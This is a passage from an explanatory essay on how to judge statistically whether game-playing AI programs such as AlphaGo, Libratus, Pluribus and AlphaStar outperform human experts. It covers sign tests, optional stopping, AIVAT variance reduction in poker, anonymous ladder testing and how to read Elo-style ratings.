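Later programs strengthened the evidence indirectly. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by self-play, beat the exact version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as in Seoul. It also beat Master by 89 to 11. The 100–0 result does not show that the older program was better than Lee, but it makes that question matter less. The lower bound in the table has the Seoul version winning 34 per cent of its games against Lee, and the lower bound from the 100 wins has AlphaGo Zero winning 97 per cent of its games against that version. Even with both of these low figures, the rating formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would beat Lee in well over 90 per cent of games. This inference assumes that strength is transitive, which is reasonable for ordinary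 play, although Go programs have since lost to players who exploited particular weaknesses. By late 2017, the evidence that a Go program had surpassed the best humans was therefore much stronger than it had been after the match in Seoul.

### What breaks the calculation

The sign test assumes that no game affects another. In a match between two players, that is seldom quite true.

Morale is the simplest example. Suppose two players are equally strong, but whoever wins the first game grows confident and wins each later game with probability 0.7. Neither has an advantage overall, because each is equally likely to win the first game. But a given player would score 15–1 or better about 1.8 per cent of the time, nearly 70 times as often as the sign test implies. Nobody has shown that anything so extreme happened to Niemeijer, but the exact p-value of a match like this is less reliable than its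 several decimal places suggest.

Dependence between results is easier to spot in a running ranking. The Generals.io program came first in ten weekly standings. Each player's rating carries over from one week to the next, so Straka and colleagues are right to warn that the standings are "not ten independent tests".

Learning and tiredness can also change the win rate during a match. Lee lost three games, won the fourth, and said that he had finally found weaknesses in the program. If he was right, AlphaGo's chances were better on the first day than on the last, and no single win rate describes the match. The final score probably overstates the program's strength if the champion is still improving at the end or is worn out. Publishing the results in order, rather than just the total, at least lets readers look for a trend.

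The tester should decide before the match how to count draws. Leaving them out of the Ataraxos series gives a p-value of 0.00026. Counting the four draws as two wins and two losses gives 17–3 and a p-value of 0.0013, while counting all four as losses gives 15–5 and a p-value of 0.021, which is still statistically significant. The choice has more effect on the apparent size of the advantage, since Ataraxos won 94 per cent of the games that had a winner but scored 85 per cent with draws as half-wins. The second figure is the better summary because the first probably leaves out some games that Ataraxos was in danger of losing. According to Sokota and colleagues, it is more willing than humans to take a draw in the opening when playing on would be unfavourable.

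Testers can also mislead themselves by stopping when they are ahead. Suppose a team plays up to 20 games against an equal opponent, calculates the p-value after every game, and announces success the first time it falls below 0.05. The team will wrongly announce success about 10 per cent of the time, twice the error rate it claims. With no limit on the number of games, it would be certain to do so eventually. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of games in advance or by using a test designed for repeated checks.

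DeepMind fixed the number of games in advance for AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Popular Science's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo Finishes Final Tournament Match With A Win* noted that the players were due to play all five games even though AlphaGo had won the match after three. The last two games weakened the statistical case for AlphaGo, raising the p-value from 0.125 at 3–0 to 0.19 at the final score of 4–1.

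The Generals.io researchers were less strict. They counted games against the two top humans up to 20 September 2026, past the end of the two-month period used for their other results. This added 7 games to the 256 against Mithraaaa, too few to change the conclusion. It also added 8 to the 50 against shimatetsu, where the result is fragile. With one win fewer, the p-value would have been 0.059 instead of 0.032. They disclosed the extension, and there is no reason to suspect that they picked the date to suit the score. Still, the result against shimatetsu is only suggestive, and the result against Mithraaaa is more reliable.

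Selective reporting is similarly misleading, and readers cannot see it. If a team has ten versions of a program, all exactly as strong as the champion, and each plays five games, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one version wins 5–0. A paper that described only that version would report a p-value of 0.03. Choosing among matches, opponents or time limits after seeing the scores misleads in the same way.

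The Fan Hui match shows how an honest team can guard against this. Both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, Fan Hui chose the time limits, and the paper lists all ten results. Without these safeguards, a reader might suspect DeepMind of keeping only the better half, because the result is statistically significant for the formal games alone but narrowly misses significance for all ten. DeepMind did keep the match secret until January 2016, though, so it could have said nothing had AlphaGo lost. The Seoul match was announced in advance and broadcast on television, so DeepMind could not have hidden a loss, which makes it stronger evidence than a private match with the same score.

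### More players, not just more games

Even a perfect test against one person measures only the program's strength against that person. The program's win rate may vary among top players, and more games against the same opponent cannot show how much, so they cannot establish whether it would beat the others.

Suppose that a tester plays n games against each of k top players. Write τ for the standard deviation of the program's true win rate from player to player, and σ for the standard deviation of a single result against one player. The variance of the average score, as an estimate for top players in general, is then

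τ²/k + σ²/(kn).

Playing more games against each person shrinks only the second term. If a program wins about 65 per cent of the time and τ is 10 percentage points, 200 games against one player leave a standard error of about 10.5 points, and more games against that player could never bring it below 10. Dividing the same 200 games among ten players reduces the standard error to about 4.6 points. The 10 points for τ is a guess, but a plausible one, given that the Ataraxos network scored 74, 62 and 55 per cent against three champions at Barrage Stratego.

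Pooling results can hide this variation. Ataraxos won 122 games and lost 64 across four Barrage series, and Sokota and colleagues report a combined p-value below 0.000013. In the closest series, the network without search beat Niemeijer 26–21, a result with a p-value of 0.28. The combined figure is strong evidence that the program beats these three champions on average, but it does not establish that the network alone was better than Niemeijer.

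How much this matters depends on the claim. If the best humans are a handful of known people, a tester can play most of them and has little need to generalise. In Barrage, for example, the three champions were among the top four in the ranking. Go has hundreds of active professionals, and only two of the very best played AlphaGo in these matches, each against a different version. A tester cannot estimate τ from a single opponent, however long the match.

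## Separating skill from luck in poker

In a single hand of poker, a beginner with two aces will usually beat a champion with worse cards. Skill shows only over many hands, so testers measure a program's average winnings per hand and the uncertainty in that average. The best-known tests all used no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. Before the first stage and after each one, players can bet any amount up to the chips they have left, or fold and lose what they have already bet. Two players start every hand with forced bets, and the larger bet is called the big blind.

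Researchers give win rates in mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the two-player game, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, and that professionals consider an edge of 50 mbb/game sizable.

That edge is tiny compared with the luck in one hand, whose result typically has a standard deviation of about 10,000 mbb, or ten big blinds. After n hands, the standard error of the average is 10,000/√n. For an edge of 50 to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 25, so

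n = (10,000/25)² = 160,000 hands.

Professionals playing four tables at once play about 180 hands an hour, so one person would need almost 900 hours. Even then, a program with a true edge of 50 mbb per hand would finish less than two standard errors ahead in half of such matches. Results vary more in some forms of the game. In DeepStack's match, the standard deviation was nearly 24,000 mbb per hand, partly because players could bet up to 200 big blinds. That figure is calculated from the error that Moravčík and colleagues report.

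Luck also makes it hard to identify the best human players. Dong Kim, who later played against three of the programs below, won a challenge match against another specialist, Nick Frame, by 139 mbb/game over 15,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 10,000 mbb/game, that margin is only 1.7 standard errors above zero. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) calls the players' own rankings largely subjective, though they draw on results like this and on who refuses to play whom.

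### Playing each deal twice

Duplicate play removes some of the luck by giving both sides the same cards. It needs two humans, who sit in separate rooms:

1. The program plays a hand against the first human.
2. The program plays the same deal against the second human with the cards reversed, so the second human holds what the program held in the other room.
3. The tester adds the two results together and treats them as one observation.

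In Ganzfried's example, the first human has aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, the program has the aces and wins $10,000 from the second human's kings. The program is $5,000 ahead over the two hands, which suggests that it got more out of the aces or lost less with the kings, even though the first human's win looks like good play on its own.

If each result has standard deviation σ and the two have correlation ρ, the average of the pair has variance

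σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

The correlation ρ between the program's results on two unrelated hands is zero. When the same cards are played in two rooms with the sides reversed, ρ becomes negative, because cards that help the program in one room tend to hurt it in the other. At ρ = −0.5, the tester needs half as many hands as with unrelated deals to reach the same precision.

In practice, play in the two rooms soon diverges. One human may immediately fold cards on which the partner loses everything, and the second deal then cancels very little of the luck. Duplicate play also doesn't remove luck from the players' own choices. Good players bluff at random intervals, and some bluffs happen to run into a strong hand.

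### Subtracting the luck from each hand

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, deals with both kinds of luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, start from the chips won in a hand and subtract an estimate of how lucky the program was at each step:

corrected result = chips won − Σ [u(what happened) − Σₐ p(a) u(a)].

The outer sum runs over every chance event, such as the deal of a card, and every decision by the program. At each step, p(a) is the probability of outcome a, and u(a) is an estimate of what the hand is worth to the program after a. The bracket is the estimated value of the actual outcome minus the average estimated value of all possible outcomes.

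In one example hand, the program and a human have each put in ten big blinds and can bet no more, with one shared card to come. The program wins with 33 of the 44 unseen cards and loses with the other 11, so it wins an average of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 big blinds. If a winning card comes, the program's result is 10. With accurate estimates, the luck is 10 − 5 = 5, and subtracting it leaves 5. If a losing card comes, the result is −10, the luck is −10 − 5 = −15, and subtracting it again leaves 5. The table shows what happens when the estimates are worse.

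| Estimated value after a winning and a losing card | Corrected result, winning card | Corrected result, losing card | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +10 | −10 | +5 | 8.7 |
| +10 and −10 (accurate) | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| +6 and −2 (poor) | +8 | −4 | +5 | 5.2 |
| −10 and +10 (backwards) | +15 | −25 | +5 | 17.3 |

The average is right in every row. Bad estimates waste the method's power, and absurd ones make the noise worse than before, but none of them shifts the average in the program's favour. This holds because the correction at any step averages

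Σₐ p(a) [u(a) − Σ_b p(b) u(b)] = Σₐ p(a) u(a) − Σ_b p(b) u(b) = 0,

whatever numbers u contains. Many testers take u from the program's own judgement of its position. This sounds like letting a player mark his own exam, but a program that overrates its chances will overrate them on both sides of the subtraction.

The same arithmetic works for the program's decisions. Suppose that in some situation it bluffs 20 per cent of the time and otherwise checks (bets nothing), and this time the human holds a strong hand. The estimated values are −8 big blinds for a bluff and −2 for a check, so the weighted average is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−2) = −3.2. AIVAT adds 4.8 big blinds to the program's result if it bluffs, to offset the bad timing, and subtracts 1.2 if it checks. Over many such hands, these corrections cancel out.

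AIVAT also averages over the cards the program might have held. The human player cannot see these cards, so he would have acted the same way whatever they were, as long as the program made the same bets. The tester can therefore replace the single result with an average over all those possible hands, weighting each by its probability given the program's strategy and bets.

Besides the results, the tester needs the human opponents' private cards, including those they folded, and the exact probability with which the program would have taken each action with every hand it could have held. The tester cannot correct for luck in human decisions because nobody knows the probabilities behind them, so a human's lucky bluff still counts as skill. The tester must also set the value estimates without looking at the hands to be scored.

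In simulated two-player hold'em, Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to reduce the standard deviation from 13,000 to about 4,000 mbb per hand, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Their estimates were crude and did not distinguish between most card situations. MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for chance events, reduced the standard deviation to about 10,600. In Leduc hold'em, a toy game small enough for almost perfect estimates, AIVAT removed 99.8 per cent of the standard deviation when the program played itself. It removed 75 per cent against an opponent that called and raised at random, because estimates based on sensible play were less accurate for that opponent.

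The method is now routine in tests between programs. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses it to score language models against the near-equilibrium strategy of GTO Wizard, a poker training service. The paper reports that the method reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about 30, so 5,000 hands are as informative as 150,000 without it.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Four matches between programs and professionals show how much these methods matter. In the table, a positive win rate means the program won. The errors for Claudico and Libratus are approximations derived from the published significance levels.

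| Program and year of match | Human opponents | Hands | Prize money or pay | Win rate, mbb/game | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 two-player specialists | 80,000 | $100,000 | −92 | 50 to 70 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 8,750 Canadian dollars | +486 | 20 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | $200,000 | +147 | 40 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, five at a table | 10,000 | $50,000 | +48 | 25 |
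| Pluribus, 2019 | 2 professionals, each against five copies | 10,000 | $2,000 each, $2,000 bonus | +33 | 15 |

Claudico, built at Carnegie Mellon University, played Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Each professional played 20,000 hands of two-player hold'em. The organisers used duplicate play, pairing Polk with Les and Kim with Li. They guaranteed each professional $10,000 and split another $60,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer among them, so everyone had a reason to keep trying.

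The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/game. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the university's announcement, called this a statistical tie because the lead was not large enough to be significant. The poker press disagreed, and Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* put that phrase in quotation marks. Ganzfried, who had helped build Claudico, called the match a relatively decisive win for the humans and said it was significant at the 90 per cent level but not at the 95 per cent level.

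Calling the result a tie was wrong, because a result that narrowly misses significance does not show that the sides are equal. The best estimate was still that Claudico lost by almost twice the margin professionals call sizable, and a true loss of 184 mbb/game would fit the data exactly as well as a true loss of zero. The university could fairly have said that it had not proved the humans better. Later that year, Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, presented the program as the first to compete with the very best humans at no-limit hold'em. That description was generous, because the program was probably losing heavily to them.

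The argument over significance also confused people because the lead needed for significance rises as more hands are played. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Poker Pros Win Against AI, But Experts Peg Match As Statistical Draw* said that the humans had led by 626,892 chips halfway through, and that a lead of about 600,000 was significant. Nobody has confirmed the second figure. But if it was right at the halfway point, the threshold at the end would have been √2 times as high, about 850,000 chips. Total luck grows with the square root of the number of hands, so the humans' lead could grow and still stop being significant.

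Individual scores from a duplicate match can also be misleading. The Robot Report listed Li 529,033 chips ahead, Polk 213,671 ahead, Kim 70,491 ahead and Les 80,482 behind, but Les may have had the worse side of the deals he shared with Polk. The totals for each pair are more informative. Kim and Li together won 150 mbb/game, and Polk and Les together won 33.

Some of the best evidence about Claudico came from single hands. The program could handle only certain bet sizes and rounded every other bet to one of these. In one hand, the rounding made it calculate that it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in nearly 10,000, and it folded a hand it should have played. Polk considered this its biggest weakness, and opponents who know of such a fault can exploit it. Expert judgement was less reliable in another case. Partway through the match, Claudico's team stopped it from making very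 large bets in the last betting round because they thought it was choosing the wrong hands for them. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had been making money.

### DeepStack and its volunteers

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, played two-player hold'em online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 players from 17 countries who described themselves as professionals. The researchers asked each player to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three who finished.

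Only 11 people completed the 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. Others stopped after a few hundred, and one stopped after seven hands. DeepStack won 492 mbb/game in chips, with a 95 per cent margin of error of ±220. Moravčík and colleagues used AIVAT to estimate the figure at 486 ± 40. They would have needed about 30 times as many hands to reach that precision by counting chips.

The correction changes individual players' results much more. In chips, Dmitry Lesnoy beat DeepStack by 87 mbb/game, with a margin of error of ±753. After AIVAT's correction, he lost by 411 ± 138. Martin Sturc, the best of the finishers, won 515 mbb/game in chips but lost 70 ± 119 after correction. DeepStack had a statistically significant advantage over every finisher except Sturc.

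DeepStack's win was not due to luck, but weak play by its opponents may explain the size of the win. DeepStack won 394 mbb/game against the players who finished their matches. Its winnings against the 22 others work out to about 740 mbb/game, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the players who finished lost around 1,000 mbb/game. Good two-player specialists do not lose at that rate, so some of these professionals were probably used to other forms of poker, careless, or both. The prizes also gave players who had fallen behind little reason to play carefully or finish.

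The study therefore shows very clearly that DeepStack was better than this group, but gives much less evidence about how it compares with the best two-player specialists. The paper's title calls DeepStack "expert-level", which is about right.

### Libratus and the repairs made overnight

Libratus played four leading two-player specialists, including Kim and Les, from 11 to 30 January 2017. The organisers used duplicate play, as in the Claudico match, but raised the number of hands to 120,000 and the prize pool to $200,000. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That margin comes to 147 mbb/game, with a p-value of about 0.0002. The program also beat each of the four players individually.

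This is the clearest of the four results. The opponents specialized in this exact game, had real money at stake and had 20 days to learn. The margin was also statistically significant when measured in chips won, so the result doesn't depend on a model of what each hand was worth.

The program the professionals faced changed during the match, however. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe a part of Libratus that ran overnight on a supercomputer to fill gaps in its strategy, using the opponents' actual bets to decide which gaps mattered most. Libratus could already work out a fresh response to an unusual bet late in a hand. Early in a hand, it still rounded bets to sizes it knew, as Claudico had, unless it had already filled that gap.

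The system was designed to repair the gaps that humans found, so it is unknown whether the four players could have learned to beat a version that didn't change.

### Pluribus, behind in chips and ahead after correction

Pluribus plays six-player poker, the most popular form of the game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it in two ways in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Each day's five came from those available in a pool of 13, all of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. Players kept the same alias throughout, so they could study one another's habits without knowing whom they were facing. The researchers did not disguise Pluribus. They set no time limit on decisions and paid each professional between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on the player's results after a correction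 for luck.

Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/game after AIVAT, with a standard error of 25.0. The win rate is 1.91 standard errors above zero, which gives the paper's one-sided p-value of 0.028. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is about 7 mbb/game. The group played 10,013 hands, but the researchers counted only the 10,000 they had planned. Including the extra 13 would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game.

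In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better got another $2,000. To further reduce the effect of luck, the researchers replayed every hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result, which should average zero against copies of itself. Elias lost 40 mbb/game with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20. Together they lost an average of 33 mbb/game with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014). Ferguson's result alone is not statistically significant.

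#### What the chips showed

Pluribus lost chips in the main experiment. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its uncorrected result as −70 mbb/game with a standard error of 88. Over 10,000 hands, that is a loss of 700 big blinds, which becomes a gain of nearly 480 after the AIVAT correction. Facebook AI, which helped run the project, wrote that Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. That figure assumes average luck, and with the cards and choices that actually came up, Pluribus would have lost about $7 per hand.

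The gap between the raw and corrected figures is not very unusual, though it looks suspicious. If the luck that AIVAT removes is roughly uncorrelated with what remains, the standard error of the removed luck is √(88² − 25²) ≈ 84 mbb/game. Pluribus was unlucky by 118 mbb/game, or 1.4 standard errors, and about one experiment in twelve would have luck at least that bad. The raw figure is too imprecise to be strong evidence against the corrected one.

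The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the correction. Brown and Sandholm released the hands but kept the code private because people could misuse it in poker games played for money. Without the program's probabilities, a reader can correct only for chance events. Kim and Sandholm tried this with several value estimates and got win rates between −98 and −22 mbb/game, with standard errors of 75 to 99. The 2019 supplement also gives each human's result after a modest correction for the private cards, and these add up to a loss of about 73 mbb/game for Pluribus. All of these estimates are within two standard errors of +48, so they are consistent with it. But every estimate made without the program's probabilities is negative, and the claim in the main experiment depends on a calculation that only the program's makers could do.

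Kim and Sandholm also showed how badly AIVAT-type methods can fail if someone chooses the value estimates after seeing the hands. Using the 10,000 Pluribus hands, they optimised the estimates to minimise the variance of the corrected results. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because poker is a zero-sum game. Next, they optimised the estimates for p-values directly. For every player, they found one set of estimates that appeared to show the player was winning and another that appeared to show the player was losing, both with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰.

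The proof that AIVAT is unbiased still holds, but it assumes that the value estimates do not depend on how the hands turned out. An optimiser that can set a separate value for every situation can fit those values to luck. Kim and Sandholm say that they know of no earlier study that made this mistake, and that the 2019 results were correct. Sandholm co-wrote both papers, so this assurance comes partly from someone who worked on Pluribus. There is no sign that the Pluribus team tuned anything after the match, and the program's basic strategy was computed beforehand. A tester can easily remove the doubt by publishing the value function, or a digital fingerprint of it, before the first hand.

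Some value estimates are much more reliable than others, so in the 2026 paper Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands with uncertain estimates. This reduced the standard error of one result from 99 to 75, which means that about 43 per cent fewer hands would be needed to reach the original error. The weights can introduce a bias, which they estimated at 3 mbb/game. The reduced error is still three times as large as the one Brown and Sandholm obtained with the program's probabilities.

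#### Does "superhuman" follow?

Brown and Sandholm argue that Pluribus's results support the claim of superhuman play. Their practical goal was to beat elite professionals consistently, because equilibrium play offers no guarantee at a table of six. They consider 48 mbb/game a very high win rate in six-player poker, especially against such strong opponents. They also say the program's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the humans found no weakness to exploit. The copies of Pluribus in the second experiment could not deliberately team up, because they neither adapted nor knew who their opponents were. One of the professionals told Carnegie Mellon University that the program had faced some of the best players in the world.

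The statistical evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals it played is adequate but not overwhelming. A one-sided test suits a claim that the program is better, but Moravčík and colleagues used the stricter two-sided test for DeepStack. By that test, the main Pluribus result has a p-value of 0.056, which is significant at the 90 per cent level but not at the 95 per cent level. Ganzfried described the humans' win over Claudico in the same way. One university called the Claudico result a tie, while Facebook AI called the Pluribus result decisive. The second Pluribus experiment strengthens the evidence considerably. Combining the two experiments gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, so Pluribus probably had an edge over these professionals.

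The steadiness of the results adds little evidence. An average day had about 830 hands, so each day's win rate had a standard error of nearly 90 mbb/game even after AIVAT. If the humans had found a trick in the second week that eliminated the program's entire edge, the daily results would probably not have shown it.

A positive win rate at a table of six also shows less than it would against one opponent. Pluribus did better than the average of the other five players, but weak players can supply the profit for several strong ones. The number of hands each professional played ranged from 488 to 9,121. The professional who played the most won 142 mbb/game after the modest correction, with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm rightly say that figures this uncertain support no conclusion about any individual. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that Pluribus was better than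 the strongest human at the table.

It is also unclear whether the pool contained the best six-player specialists. A player with $1 million in career winnings is a serious professional, but winnings also depend on stakes, years of play and luck in tournaments. The pool also included Kim and Les, who had built their reputations in the two-player game.

A human playing against five copies of Pluribus has no weak players to win from. Elias, whom Brown and Sandholm describe as an elite player of this form of poker, lost by a significant margin. This is the best evidence that Pluribus surpassed individual top humans, though it comes from one person and 5,000 hands. The test is also slightly odd because the copies had learned by playing one another and the human was the only unfamiliar opponent.

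The experiments make it likely that Pluribus was better than most of the professionals it met, when every hand started with 100 big blinds and nobody had much time to study the program. The claim that it was superhuman is plausible but goes further than the data. The researchers could have tested that claim much more rigorously by inviting ten more leading six-player specialists to play 5,000 hands each against the copies. That would have reduced the standard error of the specialists' average loss to about 7 mbb/game, and a player who could match Pluribus would have had a fair chance of standing out.

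## Testing anonymously and reading ladder ratings

There are few leading specialists, and they want to be paid for playing thousands of hands, but a public ladder provides hundreds of opponents for free. A program can join under an ordinary account name, so people play it as they would anyone else. However, the tester has little control over who the opponents are, and usually gets a rating, which is easy to misread, instead of a match score.

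### Why testers hide the program

People who know they are facing a machine may steer for strange positions that it has probably never seen, or lose interest in a game they expect to lose. Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, gave a similar reason for anonymous testing in 2019, when it announced that DeepMind's program AlphaStar would play on its European ladder. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did against players using their usual mix of strategies, under the same conditions in every match. Constant conditions also make a confidence interval more reliable, because it is calculated on the assumption that the win rate stays the same throughout.

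Hiding the program also protects it from being studied. A human who keeps losing to a known opponent can watch its games, notice its habits and try out ideas against it. Players can't do that if they don't know which account is the program's, and someone who meets it once may never learn that there was a program to study. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the anonymous games do not directly measure how far an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. AlphaStar probably did have exploitable weaknesses. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, the professional player MaNa praised the program's games but said that he could still spot some weaknesses.

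DeepMind had tested anonymously before. Around New Year 2017, an account called Master played 60 fast games of Go against professionals, including Ke Jie, on Asian servers and won them all. DeepMind then revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. If Master had been no stronger than its opponents, it would have had about one chance in 10¹⁸ of winning every game. With 95 per cent confidence, its win rate against them was at least 95 per cent. These results are much stronger evidence than AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, and they come from games against dozens of strong players instead of one.

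The Master games have drawbacks too. They were far quicker than tournament games, so they support a claim only about fast Go. Most of the professionals had only a game or two to learn from. DeepMind also kept the experiment secret until it had succeeded, as it had done with the Fan Hui match.

Master's opponents had not agreed to take part in an experiment. People who lose to a hidden program lose time and usually rating points, and their games become research data. Blizzard avoided most of this problem by announcing the AlphaStar trial beforehand and matching AlphaStar only with players who had opted in. They could opt out at any time. Blizzard warned them that a loss to AlphaStar would count towards their rating like any other, and that DeepMind would use the replays in its research. Players consented to the trial without being told which of their games were part of it.

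Vinyals and colleagues report that most players opted in. The opt-in still weakened anonymity a little, because everyone who might meet AlphaStar knew it was on the ladder and could watch for odd behaviour. It also excluded players who did not want to face a program, and nobody knows whether they were stronger or weaker than the rest.

As with AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the advance announcement also meant that DeepMind could not hide a bad result. The trial disappointed Irpan (2019), who writes in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* that he had expected the program to beat everyone in its blind games. DeepMind usually announces something only when it is very confident, so he had taken the announcement as a sign that success was certain. He later guessed that DeepMind had disclosed the trial partly for legal reasons.

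Permission from a website's owner is a weaker safeguard than an opt-in button. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) says that the owner of Gravon consented to DeepNash's matches there, but does not mention asking the players. Consent matters even more in a game like Diplomacy, where Meta's program Cicero negotiated with people who did not know they were playing a program. A tester who cannot ask beforehand without spoiling the test can at least tell the opponents afterwards, restore their rating points and let them withdraw their games.

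### From results to a rating

Most ladders use a descendant of the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each player has a single number. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the system predicts that A will score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. Only the difference between the ratings matters. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 per cent, a lead of 200 predicts 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 per cent.

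After each game, the system compares the result y (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the prediction and moves A's rating to

R_A + K(y − E),

while B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. K is a constant that sets how quickly ratings change. Suppose that K is 20 and a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700. The prediction for the weaker player is 0.24, so a win is worth 20 × 0.76 ≈ 15 points and a loss costs about 5. A rating stops climbing when the gains and losses balance, which happens when the player scores as well as the rating predicts.

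A reader can also run the formula backwards. A player who scores a fraction s against a group of opponents is ahead of them by about

400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

points. For a score of 84 per cent, this is 400 × log₁₀(0.84/0.16) = 400 × log₁₀(5.25) ≈ 288 points. That is a lead over the opponents the player met, so it could belong to a world champion among experts or to a fair club player among beginners. A perfect score gives no finite answer at all. Master's 60 wins show only that it was probably at least 515 points ahead of its opponents, the lead that corresponds to the lower bound of 95 per cent.

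An Elo number does not show how much evidence lies behind it. OpenSkill, the system used on the ladder of the strategy game Generals.io, keeps two numbers for each player, a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, which together describe a bell curve of plausible skill levels. It shrinks σ as results come in. The site displays

μ − 3σ,

which it calls stars. If the bell curve is right, the player's true skill is below this figure only about once in 740 cases.

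The displayed rating therefore favors people who play a lot. If two players both have a mean of 115, but one has a σ of 2 and the other a σ of 5, the site shows them as 109 and 100, even though their estimated skill is the same. When Straka and colleagues recalculated ratings for everyone on the Generals.io ladder, they started each player with a mean of 50 and a σ of 50/3, which displays as zero. New players begin at the bottom because there are no results yet from which to estimate their skill, and they rise partly because σ shrinks as they play more games.

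### How a ladder distorts a rating

A ladder pairs players with similar ratings, which pushes everyone's win rate towards 50 per cent. A grandmaster who plays only grandmasters and a beginner who plays only beginners may both win half their games. A win rate therefore indicates a player's strength only when the reader knows the opponents' ratings.

Matchmaking cannot find the best player an opponent of equal strength, so that player's rating depends on extrapolation. Straka and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of their Generals.io program against human opponents of different ratings. From it they estimated that the program would win half of its games against someone with 132 stars (95 per cent interval 120–151). But the highest-rated human it met regularly peaked at 109 stars. When they fitted the curve only to games against players with at least 90 stars, the estimate fell to 123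 and the interval widened to 108–217. The program was well above its opponents, but its games cannot show exactly how far.

Short trials make ratings unstable. AlphaStar played the StarCraft race Zerg in 30 games, and Vinyals and colleagues also give separate ratings by the opponent's race. AlphaStar won five of six games against other Zerg players, for a rating of 6,500, and five of ten against Terran players, for a rating of 5,531. Two more lucky wins against Terran would have removed much of the gap, though the program may really have been better against Zerg. Playing as Protoss, it won all four of its games against Terran, so it has no rating for that matchup.

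Ratings also drift when nobody's skill has changed. A frozen version of the Generals.io program played under two account names for two months. After the site began a new season on 3 May 2026, the better of the two accounts finished the first week with 103.55 stars. Five weeks later, the leading account had 121.92. Much of the rise probably came from the rating becoming less uncertain. If the program had still been training, the tester could easily have mistaken the rise for improvement.

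Humans on the same ladder can lose stars for reasons unrelated to skill. The site takes away about one star a day from players who have been inactive for more than 48 hours, which penalises people who take breaks but not a program that keeps playing. Many players also use several accounts. Mithraaaa, one of the two top humans, had three, and another leading player had six. Splitting games between accounts makes each account's rating more uncertain, which lowers its star count.

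Comparisons across years are even less reliable. If everybody on a ladder improves equally, their ratings don't change, so a rating of 1800 can mean much better play than it did ten years before. Gravon's all-time Stratego table uses ranked games going back to 2002. DeepNash's place in it is based on comparing two weeks of play in 2022 with careers that may have peaked much earlier.

A pool made only of programs can produce a precise rating that predicts little about play against humans. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the ratings of experimental versions of AlphaStar from 11,000 games each. A version trained by simple self-play and a version trained partly against its predecessors had almost equal ratings, at 1,519 and 1,540. But against the past opponent each found hardest, the first won 46 per cent of games on average and the second won 71 per cent. The rating of the self-play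 version did not show that it had lost the ability to beat some of its own earlier versions.

Perolat and colleagues added two rules to DeepNash. One helped the program track which attacks an opponent had declined, and the other removed obvious mistakes. Neither made a significant difference when DeepNash played a copy of itself without them, but both seemed to prevent errors that the team had seen in games against people. A team that had tested only against programs might have concluded that the rules were useless.

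The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary too. In AlphaStar's training league, DeepMind gave a rating of zero to the game's strongest built-in bot, and in its smaller experiments to a bot that does nothing. A rating of 1,540 on such a scale is not comparable to a human's rating on the public ladder, or even to a program's rating in another experiment.

### AlphaStar on Battle.net

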